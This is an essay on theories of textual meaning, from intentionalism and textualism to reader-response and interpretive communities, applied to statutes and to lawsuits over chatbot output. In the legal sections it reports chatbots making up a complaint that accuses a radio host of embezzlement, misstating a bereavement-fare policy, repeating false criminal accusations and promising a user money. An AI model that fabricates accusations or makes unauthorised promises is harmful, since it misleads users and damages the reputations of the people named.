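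This is persuasive, but an intentionalist could make all the same points, since they are also good evidence of what Donne had in mind. The two positions differ when the author can be asked. T. S. Eliot's Prufrock has heard mermaids singing, and a song by Donne also mentions mermaids singing. In 1946 a critic could have written to Eliot to find out whether he was alluding to it. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that Eliot's answer could settle a bet but would have nothing to do with the poem. They would ask whether the line makes better sense as an allusion to Donne. They rather doubted that it does, and admitted that their method might produce no certain answer.

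The dilemma overlooks that a plan can succeed without the poem showing that it has. The last lines of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" can express consolation, as Bateson reads them, or horror, as Brooks does. If Wordsworth meant consolation, he succeeded, because the words can bear that meaning, but nobody could tell this from the words alone. Modest intentionalists, who use the author's intention to choose among the meanings the words allow, need only cases like this one to support their view. Wimsatt and Beardsley would have to say that the poem means both things, or rely on Beardsley's hope that coherence will decide between them.

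They also compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, where all that matters is whether it works. An obvious objection is that a pudding isn't about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*, Beardsley could answer that newspapers are about things too, and that someone still has to show why having a meaning should make the maker's intentions relevant. That demand is fair, and Hirsch's argument that words alone leave several meanings open is probably the best attempt to meet it.

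### Misprints, old words and unnoticed meanings

In *The Possibility of Criticism* (1970), Beardsley gave three more arguments against identifying what a text means with what its author meant.

The first is that some texts have a meaning that no author gave them. His example is the sentence "Jensen argued like a man filled with righteous indigestion", in which a mechanical printing error had changed "indignation" to "indigestion". Nobody meant "indigestion", but anyone who knows English can understand the sentence, and has to understand it to find it funny. An intentionalist can reply that the sentence isn't strictly a text, and that we call it one only because it so closely resembles the sentences people write on purpose.

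That reply works less well for an example in *Against Confusion*, by the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs (1988). Hobbs types 1129.35 − 959.47 into a pocket calculator, which displays 169.88. The designer and the manufacturer almost certainly never considered this subtraction, and Hobbs thinks that attributing an intention to the calculator would trivialise the idea of intention. Yet he may copy the number onto his tax return, sign the form and become legally responsible for his reading of it.

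The intentionalist might say that the designers intended the calculator to display correct answers, even to sums they never thought of. But if a fault makes it display 168.88 when the correct answer is 169.88, the display still means 168.88, not what the designers intended. Their intentions may explain why the marks on the screen count as decimal numbers, but the rules for reading decimals determine which number they represent.

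Hobbs himself doesn't extend this to every machine. If a program that strings English words together at random produced "Ronald Reagan is a communist", he would not call the result a text, and would compare it to a cloud that looks like a dog. One of his reasons is that nobody would believe the sentence on that basis. This seems to confuse trusting a sentence with understanding it. The program gives nobody a reason to think that Reagan was a communist, but a textualist can say that the words mean just what they would mean in a newspaper. (Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić have developed an account of chatbot language that also rests on convention.)

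Beardsley's second argument is that a text's meaning can change after its author dies, when the author can no longer change what he meant. A poem of 1744 contains the line "He raised his plastic arm". "Plastic" then meant able to mould or shape things, but since the twentieth century "plastic arm" has also meant an artificial limb, and Beardsley concluded that the line had acquired a new meaning. By the same reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the carol line "Now we don our gay apparel" would have become a call to dress in drag in the 1970s. If old texts changed meaning whenever the language did, critics would have no stable object to be right or wrong about. Beardsley badly wanted criticism to be objective, and he seems to have dropped the argument later.

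A textualist can avoid the problem by reading words according to the language of their date. But the second argument then fails, because the meaning of a line read in the English of 1744 is as fixed as what the dead poet meant by it. In a footnote to their essay, Wimsatt and Beardsley had taken a middle position, allowing a word's later history to add meanings relevant to the poem's "original pattern". This presumably rules out the artificial limb.

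The third argument is that a text can have meanings its author didn't notice, and so didn't intend. Beardsley's earlier book *Aesthetics* (1958) uses the example of A. E. Housman's poem "1887", which is about Queen Victoria's jubilee and the soldiers who died in her service. Housman writes of the soldiers, "Themselves they could not save". The line echoes the mockery of Christ on the cross, and many readers find it hard to take the poem's repeated "God save the Queen" at face value after that. Housman said he intended no irony. Beardsley thought Housman was probably wrong about his own poem, because a sentence's meaning depends on the habits of "the whole speaking community", and the author is only one member of it.

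An intentionalist can answer that Housman was ironic without realising it, or that his denial should at least count for something. Readers see irony here that Housman denied, whereas many readers of Defoe's pamphlet missed the irony Defoe intended.

All three arguments are meant to show that textual meaning differs from the author's meaning. If even one of them works, it refutes Knapp and Michaels. It also refutes Holloway's *A Defense of “Extreme” Intentionalism* (2025), which argues that authors' intentions are both necessary and sufficient to fix what their works mean. The misprint and the calculator seem to justify that conclusion. But Beardsley also believed that an author's intention provides no direct evidence of what a text means, and none of the arguments shows this. People usually say what they mean, so what someone meant is normally a good guide to what she said. A defender of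 textual meaning can accept that without inconsistency, as long as she treats the author's testimony as evidence about the words and doesn't let it overrule them.

### Convention with and without context

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Beardsley's position conventionalism because it treats linguistic and literary conventions as enough to determine what a work means. In the barest version, an interpreter may use only grammar, dictionaries and genre conventions, not facts about the occasion on which the work was written.

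Suppose that a passenger who has spent nine hours on the floor of an airport terminal says, "What a wonderful airline." By the rules of English, she has praised the airline. Her sentence can't be identified as ironic from a dictionary, since a passenger who had just received a free upgrade could say the same words sincerely. The conventions of English alone therefore give the wrong meaning, or at best a list of possible meanings. If conventionalists may also consider the public circumstances, such as the nine hours, the floor and the common habit of complaining by pretending to praise, they can explain the irony without appealing to anyone's mental state.

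But perhaps the passenger was sincere, because the staff had been kind and brought her a blanket. The conventionalist must then say that her remark was ironic even though she wasn't being ironic. This sounds odd, but Beardsley said the same about Housman.

Philosophers who insist on context distinguish a text from a work. A text is a sequence of words and is the same wherever it appears, while a work depends partly on the circumstances in which someone produced it. For example, a poem may be revolutionary because of what other poets were writing at the time, and a reader who knows only the words will miss this. Philosophers disagree about whether Beardsley could accept the distinction. Stephen Davies has argued that Beardsley's position leaves room for context, and Beardsley's later theory of fiction also suggests this for some texts. He held that people use sentences to perform acts such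 as accusing or warning, and that a novelist only imitates these acts, as a mime imitates climbing a ladder. Spectators can recognise the ladder without asking the mime. But Beardsley accepted that nonfiction writers can perform such acts for a real audience, and which act someone has performed depends partly on the circumstances.

The airline's reply is nonfiction, so a conventionalist of this kind can use context to decide when the 24 hours begin. But the customer's question suggests one starting point, and usual airline practice suggests another. Both are public, so the conventionalist also needs a way to decide which part of the context counts.

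### The enacted words

Lawyers who hold a version of this view are called textualists. They think a statute means what a reasonable reader would have understood its words to mean, in context, when the legislature passed it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, expressed much the same idea in 1899. He asked what the words would mean "in the mouth of a normal speaker of English" who used them in the same circumstances, rather than what a particular man had meant.

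Textualists have a reason for their view that literary critics lack. Unlike a poem, a statute imposes obligations that people can be imprisoned for breaking, and they can find out what it requires only by reading it. In the United States, both houses of Congress vote on the words of a bill and present them to the President, but they don't do this with a committee's report on what the words are supposed to achieve. Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice most closely associated with textualism, said that "it is the law that governs, not the intent of the lawgiver".

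Textualists also share Radin's doubt that a legislature, such as the 535-member Congress, has a single intention about an unclear word. Even if Ekins is right that legislators share a plan, they may never have considered the case before the court.

The argument about binding people is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. Someone could agree with Hirsch that every text means what its author meant and still be a textualist about law, because she thinks, on political grounds, that courts should hold citizens only to what they could have read.

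The same principle can also hurt an author, because an author who has no authority over what his words mean can't defend himself by explaining what he meant by them. Wimsatt and Beardsley claim that a published text belongs to the public. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, likens this claim to the attitude of the judges who tried William Prynne, a Puritan whom the Star Chamber punished in 1634 for a book against stage plays.

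### *Smith v. United States*

John Angus Smith went to Florida to buy cocaine to resell. He offered an undercover officer his MAC-10, a gun modified to fire automatically, for two ounces of the drug. Federal law imposes an additional sentence on anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. The additional sentence was five years for an ordinary gun and thirty for a machine gun or a gun with a silencer. Prosecutors had charged Smith with using the MAC-10 but not with carrying it, so the thirty years depended on whether a man who tries to trade a gun for drugs "uses" it.

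In *Smith v. United States*, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that Smith had used his gun, within the meaning of the statute, to get cocaine. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1993) began from the rule that a word the statute doesn't define has its ordinary meaning. She found in a dictionary that to use something is to "convert to one's service" or to employ it, which Smith had done with his gun. Smith argued that the law applied only to people who use a gun as a weapon, but the statute doesn't include the words "as a weapon."

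Scalia dissented, although he also began from ordinary meaning. He wrote that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether your grandfather's cane is hanging in the hallway. He argued that "uses a firearm" likewise means using it for its normal purpose. O'Connor replied that the first use to come to mind needn't be the only one, and pointed out that the most notorious use of a cane in American history was to beat Senator Charles Sumner in the Senate in 1856.

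O'Connor and Scalia disagreed about what ordinary meaning is. She asked which acts the verb "use" can cover, and he asked what people would normally convey by the whole phrase. Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether he drinks, and the patient says yes because he drinks water. His answer fits the dictionary, but he has misunderstood the question. If ordinary meaning is what competent speakers would understand, Scalia seems to have been right about the phrase taken by itself.

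O'Connor had a better argument from a neighbouring part of the same law, which lets the government seize guns that people intended to be "used" in certain offences. Several of these offences are illegal sales or exports, which can happen without anyone firing a gun or threatening someone with it. "Used" must include trading there, and it would be strange for Congress to mean something narrower a few lines earlier. A defender of Scalia can reply that readers can infer the kind of use from the list of illegal sales, whereas the provision about drug crimes contains no such list. This reply is reasonable, but it means a reader can't settle the question from the phrase alone.

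Fourteen years later, in *Watson v. United States*, the Court considered the opposite trade and held that a person who gives drugs and receives a gun does not "use" the gun (Souter, 2007). This is a sensible reading of the English word, since a man who pays for his dinner with a watch has used the watch, but the restaurant that accepts it has not. Under the two decisions together, however, only the person who trades away the gun has used it, even though the gun is equally dangerous whichever way it changes hands.

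### The purposivist reply

Purposivists think judges should read a statute in the way that best serves its purpose. They can say the trouble in these cases comes from using a dictionary or an imagined speaker to settle a question about public safety. O'Connor herself quoted a lower court's view that guns make drug deals more dangerous whether people trade them or keep them for protection. In an earlier case, a man had arranged to trade a MAC-10 for the chemicals needed to make methamphetamine. When a deputy sheriff stopped him for a traffic violation, he shot the deputy with the gun. If the law's purpose is to keep guns out of the drug trade, it should apply to both Smith and Watson.

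Purposivists also answer the point about 535 legislators by arguing that a court can infer a statute's purpose from its provisions. Similarly, people can work out what a corkscrew is for by looking at what it does, without knowing how many people designed it or whether they agreed.

The textualist's best response is that a statute's purpose can be described more or less broadly. If this statute is meant to stop people from shooting or threatening each other during drug deals, Smith's offer falls outside its purpose. Congress could have punished everyone who has a gun anywhere near a drug deal, but it wrote "uses or carries". Legislators often compromise by agreeing on words while disagreeing about goals, and a judge who pursues the broad purpose may undo the compromise. This is a good reason to respect a clear limit in the text, but it helps less when the dispute is about where the limit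 lies, as in *Smith*. Textualists also consult purpose themselves, as far as the text reveals it.

Textualists also correct obvious slips. One rule of evidence restricted the use of a witness's criminal record where it might prejudice "the defendant". Read literally, it would have protected the person being sued in a civil case but not the person suing. Scalia thought this absurd and agreed to give "defendant" a different meaning. A textualist can defend this without appealing to what the drafters thought, because any sensible reader would see that something had gone wrong. She could not use the same argument to correct the airline clerk who typed "within 24 hours of departure" when he meant "of booking". Some rail companies allow free cancellation on the last day, so the mistyped rule is believable, and the airline would have to honour it.

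### A language, a date and a context

To read a text in this way, a person has to know its language as people used it at the time. She has to know the English of 1744 to understand the plastic arm, and that "trepidation" was a term in the old astronomy to understand Donne's stanza. She also has to know enough about the circumstances to tell praise from irony, or a rule from a joke, but she doesn't need to know who the author was or what he was thinking.

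A textualist may still imagine a speaker. Holmes imagined a normal speaker of English, and Wimsatt and Beardsley attributed the thoughts in a poem to a dramatic speaker rather than the poet. *Beardsley and the Implied Author* argues that Beardsley also relied on something very like Booth's implied author. Lin, in *Beardsley on literature, fiction, and nonfiction*, finds that Beardsley even tolerated a weak form of intentionalism. A textualist can accept an imagined speaker without contradiction, since that speaker is not the actual author, but doing so brings her close to the hypothetical intentionalists.

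Interpretation depends greatly on what this speaker and her audience are supposed to know. Hobbs describes interpretation as a mathematical function of two arguments, a text and a set of beliefs. He compares critics who ignore the beliefs to people quarrelling about multiplication. One side says the product of 2 is hopelessly indeterminate, because it is 4 when the other number is 2 and 10 when the other number is 5. The other side insists it is always 4. On his account, a reader should state the beliefs that support her interpretation. Whether some beliefs deserve more authority than others is, for him, a separate question.

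Legal textualists read a statute with the beliefs a reasonable reader would have had when it was enacted. But the airline's customer has no statute or custom for deciding whether to read the chatbot's reply with a travel agent's beliefs or an ordinary traveller's.

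## Reader-relative meaning: what a reader takes from the text

On one view, the beliefs that count are the customer's, because she is the reader. The airline's reply then means, for her, whatever she took it to mean. In the 1960s and 1970s many literary critics, mainly in Germany and the United States, moved towards this view, and their work became known as reader-response criticism. They were reacting against Wimsatt and Beardsley, who had warned critics not to confuse a poem with its effects on readers.

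### What readers do with a text

The German scholar Wolfgang Iser thought that a literary text is full of gaps that a reader has to fill to follow it. If one chapter ends with a man leaving his house with a gun and the next begins at a funeral, the reader supplies a death and probably a killer. She also forms expectations about what comes next, and if the story goes another way, she revises her view of what she has already read. Iser compared a text to the night sky, where the stars are fixed but one viewer connects them into a plough and another into a dipper.

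The missing starting point in the airline's reply is a gap of this kind, and the customer filled it with what she knew about trains. Iser thought that gaps draw a reader into a novel, but in a refund rule they are usually a fault.

Louise Rosenblatt, an American critic, described reading as a transaction. She called the marks on the page the "text" and used "poem" for the event of a particular reader reading them. She once gave students four lines by Robert Frost without naming him. The lines mention a play with a long run, some actors fighting and a hope that nothing goes wrong with the lighting. Readers tended at first to picture a theatre, an image they brought to the text themselves. But the speaker also worries about the sun, which doesn't fit a theatre, so some readers started again and decided that the play was human life on earth.

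Rosenblatt also thought that people read in different ways for different purposes. A mother whose child has swallowed poison reads the label on the bottle only to find the antidote. Rosenblatt called this efferent reading, from the Latin for "carry away". In aesthetic reading, the reader focuses on what they live through while reading. Most readings fall somewhere between the two.

Hans Robert Jauss, a colleague of Iser's at Konstanz, studied what whole generations of readers bring to a book, which he called their horizon of expectations. It includes the genres they know and the conventions they are used to. One of his examples is the trial of Gustave Flaubert in 1857 for offending public morals with *Madame Bovary*. The prosecutor quoted a passage in which Emma Bovary looks in a mirror and rejoices just after being unfaithful, and complained that the author was glorifying adultery. Readers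 were used to novelists who told them what to think of their characters. Flaubert had reported Emma's thoughts without quotation marks or comment, so the prosecutor took them for Flaubert's own. The court acquitted Flaubert, and later readers learned to recognise the technique.

The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that all understanding starts from the reader's situation. As soon as the first few words make sense, the reader projects a meaning for the whole text, using mostly unexamined assumptions. Gadamer called these assumptions prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made in advance. He didn't think readers should try to get rid of them, because readers need expectations to notice when a text contradicts them. If the reading goes well, the reader's outlook and that of the text merge into a wider one, which he called a fusion of horizons. His model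 was a judge, who understands a statute only by working out what it requires in the case before him.

Hirsch objected that a reader can't merge her outlook with a past one unless she can first grasp the past one. If she can do that, she can recover what the author meant. Gadamer could answer that she never grasps the past outlook completely. This may be true, but it is also true of most things people find out about the past. Every reader starts from her own situation, but it doesn't follow that readers can't reach the same interpretation, or that none of them has got closer to the truth.

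### The argument of "The Death of the Author"

"The Death of the Author" (1967), by the French critic Roland Barthes, opens with a sentence from Balzac's story *Sarrasine*, in which a sculptor falls in love with a castrato he takes for a woman. The sentence describes how womanly the castrato seems. Barthes asks who is speaking. It might be the sculptor, Balzac, or the received wisdom of the time, but Barthes says we can never know, because writing destroys every voice.

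Barthes also argues that no writer is the source of what he writes. A text is a tissue of quotations from the surrounding culture, and a writer can only mix them. If he tries to express a feeling of his own, he finds it comes in words other people have already used. Barthes's third argument is that giving a text an author limits it, because a critic who has found the author believes he has explained the text and can stop. Barthes wants critics to disentangle a text without looking for a secret underneath.

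Barthes thought that if the author doesn't hold the strands of a text together, the reader must. Hence his slogan that the birth of the reader must be at the cost of the death of the Author. In Greek tragedy, for example, characters misunderstand each other because each hears only one sense of an ambiguous word, while the audience hears both. But Barthes's reader has no history, biography or psychology, and is only the place where the strands meet. A customer who remembers her rail company's rules has a history, so she is not this reader. People often quote the slogan to defend purely personal readings, but "The Death of the Author" doesn't support them.

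The first argument concludes too quickly that something isn't so because we can't know it. Devitt distinguishes what makes an interpretation correct from how anyone finds out that it is. On that distinction, the sentence may well express the sculptor's infatuated thoughts even if no reader can prove it. The second argument is also weak, because people can mean "I'm sorry" even though the phrase is about as second-hand as language gets. The third is good advice for a critic who stops too soon, but an intentionalist could give it too.

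### Can a reader be wrong?

Reader-centred theorists make two claims. The modest claim is that readers contribute to what they find in a text by filling gaps, choosing between senses and bringing expectations to it. Iser, Rosenblatt, Jauss and Gadamer all defend some version of this claim, and few of their opponents would deny it. The strong claim is that each reading creates its own meaning, and the text has no other meaning that the reading could match. The American critic David Bleich came close to this when he argued that the text a critic interprets exists only in the reader's mind.

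The main objection to the strong claim is that readers make mistakes. In Jane Austen's *Emma* (1815), Emma is alone in a carriage with Mr Elton, who has been drinking, and he is soon "actually making violent love to her". A reader today may conclude that he has assaulted her, but in Austen's time the phrase meant that he was passionately declaring his love. If each reading makes its own meaning, this reader's *Emma* contains an assault, and the reader hasn't misread anything. Yet if a friend explains the old sense of the phrase, the reader will say that she got it wrong.

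The strong claim also makes it hard to see how readers could disagree. If one reader finds an assault in the carriage and another finds a proposal, each of them is simply reporting on her own text. (Bleich would presumably have told anyone who took him for a follower of Hirsch that she had misunderstood him.)

Many reader-centred critics reply that they never meant just any reader. Iser wrote about an "implied reader", a role that the text lays out for real readers, and other critics proposed readers with all the knowledge a work calls for, much like the informed audience of the hypothetical intentionalists. A suitable reader of *Emma* knows the English of 1815, so she understands what Mr Elton is doing. This rules out the mistake, but someone has to decide what the suitable reader knows. After that, no actual reader's response determines the meaning, and the position is close to that of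 a textualist who reads words by the language of their date.

Another reply is that the text limits how it can be read. Rosenblatt required that everything in a reading have a basis in the words and that nothing in the text contradict it. The assault reading has a basis in the words, but it fits badly with the rest of the book. Afterwards Emma worries chiefly about her friend Harriet, who had hoped to marry Mr Elton, and nobody treats him as dangerous. Norman Holland also accepted a limit. He studied how five students read William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily" and found that each remade it to suit his or her own personality, but he said that a reader who took Emily for an Eskimo would not be responding to the story at all.

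These limits are reasonable, but they work only if the passages about Harriet already mean something that the reader didn't make up. They therefore support the modest claim and count against the strong one. They are also less useful for short texts. For example, nothing in "You can cancel free of charge within 24 hours" contradicts the customer's belief that she can wait until Friday.

A defender of the strong claim can also deny that anyone was looking for one correct reading. Barthes would say this, and so might a director who sets *Hamlet* on a space station, knowing that Shakespeare didn't. If the director makes no claim about what the play means, he can't be wrong about it. This defence works for Rosenblatt's aesthetic reading but not for the poison label. It also fails for the airline's reply, because the customer wants to know whether she can get her money back, and an interesting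 reading experience won't satisfy her.

### The reasonable reader

Lawyers need a standard that accounts for how readers understand a text without letting each of them decide what it means. They often use the reasonable reader, an imagined person of ordinary sense, without any one person's peculiarities, in the position of the actual audience. A judge asks how this reader would have understood the disputed words, given the surrounding text and the background that the audience had.

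The reader has a more direct role in defamation law than in textualist readings of statutes, because a reputation consists of what other people think, and a false statement harms it through what they take the statement to mean. The publisher's intention may therefore be irrelevant. In an English case of 1910, a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The writer said he had invented the name. A barrister called Artemus Jones sued and won, after friends testified that they had taken the sketch to be about him.

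A publisher can also win a libel case because of how readers would understand the words. AEI, an American think tank, gives the example of a mock advertisement in *Hustler* magazine in which the preacher Jerry Falwell had sex with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell lost his libel claim because the jury thought no reasonable reader would take the advertisement as a statement of fact about him.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

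In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT summarised an imaginary complaint that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he had to show that people could reasonably understand the statement as "describing actual facts" about him.

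Judge Tracie Cason ruled in May 2025 that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's summary of the complaint as fact. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists the circumstances she relied on. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the complaint and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI had warned in its terms of use that ChatGPT's answers might be inaccurate. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had the real complaint to check against, and found out within about ninety minutes that the summary was false.

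Cason assumed a reader who knew much of what Riehl knew. Someone who had never used a chatbot and had no copy of the complaint might reasonably have believed the sentence. So the ruling leaves open whether the sentence would have been defamatory if ChatGPT had produced it for someone else.

Cason also relied on what Riehl believed. According to Goldman's summary in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl didn't believe it. This seems to confuse belief with understanding, as Hobbs did with his random program. Riehl must have understood that the summary accused Walters of embezzlement, or he couldn't have discovered that it was false. His disbelief is a good reason to think that Walters suffered no harm, and Walters conceded that he had no actual damages, which was a separate ground for the ruling.

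Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters answered the disclaimers by comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether something is true and then repeats it anyway. The comparison is fair. A reader of the *Hustler* parody knows that it isn't meant to inform her about Falwell, but a person who asks ChatGPT for a summary wants information. A warning that the summary may be wrong gives her reason to be careful with it, but she may still take it as a claim about what happened. Goldman, who thought the lawsuit was hopeless anyway, notes that if such disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, there will be no more cases of this kind. AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check chatbots' answers.

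Nobody had to establish what ChatGPT or OpenAI meant by the summary. OpenAI's conduct and state of mind mattered only to whether it was at fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and he couldn't. He also argued that releasing a system known to make such mistakes was negligent in itself. Cason answered that, under that argument, OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been.

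### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights, applied in time, and learned that Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the claim for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

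To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. No one seriously disputed what the chatbot's sentence said, and an Air Canada employee had admitted that its words were misleading. The question about the reader was whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on them.

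Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The chatbot's reply contained a link to that page, so a textualist might count the page as part of the context. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or should know that the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. Riehl had received several warnings and had the original document to hand. The two rulings are compatible because a reasonable person would have been more suspicious in Riehl's position than in Moffatt's.

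Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, not what the chatbot intended or what the employees who wrote the policy had meant. The airline didn't tell the tribunal anything about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling can't depend on whether a language model produced the sentence.

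This approach might disappoint the customer with the Saturday flight. It would probably protect her until noon on Wednesday, the deadline nearly everyone else took from the reply, but not until Friday. Even on Wednesday morning she may have lost nothing, because Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. Without the airline's false statement, the customer would still have had a ticket she couldn't cancel. She would have a better claim if she gave up the flight because she expected a refund.

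### Later rulings

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) took a different view of whether actual readers must believe an accusation. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, had sued Google because its AI systems repeatedly produced accusations against him, including that he had a criminal record and had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google did not claim that the accusations were true, but relied on *Walters* in asking the court to dismiss the case. The judge refused in July 2026. Under Delaware law, the people who read the accusations need not have believed them, as long as a third party "would understand" them as defamatory.

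This treats understanding and belief as separate questions, which seems right. Adams left the effect of disclaimers undecided until both sides had produced their evidence, because there was none yet on which warnings Google had shown, who had seen them or how prominent they were. Starbuck will also have to prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were. As in *Walters*, somebody's state of mind matters to blame but doesn't determine what the statements meant.

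Starbuck also claimed that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him, a number he got from Google's AI. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams let the claim stand for the time being, because at that stage of a lawsuit it only had to be possible.

Intention was decisive in a Chinese court case in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that when he challenged the chatbot, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese online magazine, the court reasoned that an AI system cannot make a legally binding expression of intent, and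 that the developer had not authorised this one to express any intent on its behalf.

Liang had understood the promise, but a promise, at least in this court's view, binds only somebody who intended to make it or authorised it. The airline could use the same argument if its customer claimed that the chatbot's reply was an offer to let her cancel. She would do better to rely on *Moffatt* and say that the reply gave her false information, because a false statement can mislead a reader whether or not anyone meant it.

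A reasonable reader's expectations of a chatbot may also change. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that the more people trust these systems, the harder it will be to maintain, even with disclaimers, that no reasonable user takes their answers as fact. Jauss would have called this a change in the horizon of expectations. A sentence that was once harmless could become defamatory a few years later, even under the same warning.

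### Protecting machine speech for the sake of its receivers

In *Robotica*, Collins and Skover use the receiver for a different purpose, to protect what computers produce from government censorship. Siraganian summarizes their argument in *Against Theory, now with bots!* before attacking it. Collins and Skover take from Iser, Jauss and other reader-response critics the idea that readers give a text its meaning. They add that American courts already judge some kinds of speech by their value to the audience. Advertising, for example, is constitutionally protected largely because of what it offers consumers. They conclude that a search result or a spoken weather forecast should also be protected if the people who receive it find it meaningful and useful, whether or not the machine is a legal person or has any intentions.

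Collins and Skover adapt Knapp and Michaels's story of the poem on the beach. In the new version, a woman out walking during a time of political unrest sees a peace symbol that the tide has made in the sand by accident. Collins and Skover think the symbol still means something to her, and that a computer's output is similar.

Siraganian answers that the woman has made a mistake, and that her mistake doesn't turn the marks into a sign. She cites Stanley Fish, one of the critics *Robotica* relies on, who had changed his mind by 2005. Fish imagined a rock with the word "help" apparently carved into it. Anyone who learns that erosion made the marks will stop trying to interpret them. Siraganian also argues that usefulness is too weak a test. If a program produced random words from dead languages that nobody could understand, and the average person found this valuable, the output would qualify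 as protected speech under that test.

She adds, about the legal precedents, that lawyers discussing a speaker's intent usually mean a state of mind, such as a wish to cause harm. Courts may ignore that state of mind in advertising cases without deciding that words can mean something when nobody intended them to mean anything.

Collins and Skover could reach their conclusion without a theory of meaning. If a government forbade voice assistants to mention a strike, it would be keeping information from people who asked for it, which is objectionable even if Knapp and Michaels are right about language. But value to the receiver can't be what makes something speech. A sailor can infer from a red sky at night that good weather is coming, and may find this more reliable than the forecast, yet nobody regards the sky as protected speech. A voice assistant's forecast differs from the sky because it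 consists of English words and because people built the system to answer questions with them, and neither fact is about the listener.

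## Communal meaning: what a community of readers or speakers makes of the words

On the communal view, a text's meaning depends on a community's shared use of words, which neither the author nor any one reader can change alone. English words can convey a weather forecast, for example, only because many people use them in much the same way. Literary critics reached this view by asking why trained readers agree about poems, and philosophers of language reached it separately by asking how a word comes to mean anything.

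### Fish's interpretive communities

*Interpreting the "Variorum"* (Fish, 1976) starts from a commentary on Milton that collects some 270 years of scholarly argument about difficult lines. One sonnet invites a friend to share good food, wine and music, and ends by saying that a man who can judge such delights "and spare / To interpose them oft, is not unwise". "Spare" could mean "leave time for", which recommends the pleasures, or "refrain from", which warns against them. A. S. P. Woodhouse, one of the commentary's editors, thought the evidence plainly favoured "refrain from", but his co-editor, Douglas Bush, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Fish thinks both were asking the wrong question. The lines lead a reader to expect a verdict but don't give one, so she has to decide for herself how often to enjoy such evenings, and for Fish this experience is what the lines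 mean.

So far this is reader-response criticism, but Fish then challenges his own method. His readings of Milton depend on line endings, where a reader pauses, guesses at the sense and often has to revise the guess. He now argues that a line is a unit only for people who have learned to pay attention to lines. Alliteration likewise depends on spelling conventions, or on which differences between sounds a listener has learned to hear. Fish concludes that ways of reading, which he calls interpretive strategies, produce the features that critics claim to find in the text.

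If that is right, it is puzzling that readers ever agree. Fish explains that they belong to interpretive communities, groups of people who share strategies and so make the same text out of the same page. One of his examples is Augustine's rule for reading the Bible, which holds that everything in Scripture teaches the love of God and neighbour. If a passage doesn't seem to, the reader should take it figuratively until it does. People who follow this rule will always find the same message. Fish thinks any set of strategies can work like this, though few have done so for as long.

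Fish denies that this makes meaning subjective, because nobody invents interpretive strategies alone. When a student called William Newlin waved his hand in one of Fish's classes, everyone else saw a request to speak. Young children might have seen a request to go to the toilet. In a later interview with Parker, *Stanley Fish*, Fish explained that he had introduced interpretive communities to avoid the old question of whether meaning is in the text or in the reader.

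### The names on the blackboard

In the summer of 1971, Fish taught two classes in the same room in Buffalo, New York. After the first, on linguistics and literary criticism, he left its assignment on the blackboard. It was a column of surnames belonging to five linguists and a literary critic: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman (?). He had added the question mark because he couldn't remember whether Ohmann had one *n* or two. Before the second class arrived, he drew a frame around the names and wrote "p. 43" above it. These students had been studying seventeenth-century English religious poetry, and he told them the text on the board was a religious poem.

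The students interpreted it easily, finding a meaning for every name except Hayes. Jacobs suggested Jacob's ladder, a traditional image of the Christian's ascent to heaven. *Rosenbaum* is German for "rose tree", which suggested the Virgin Mary, often described as a rose without thorns. They read Thorne as the crown of thorns, and Levin as both the priestly tribe of Levi and the unleavened bread of the exodus. Ohman could be "omen", "Oh Man" or "amen". One student counted letters and reported that the most prominent were S, O and N.

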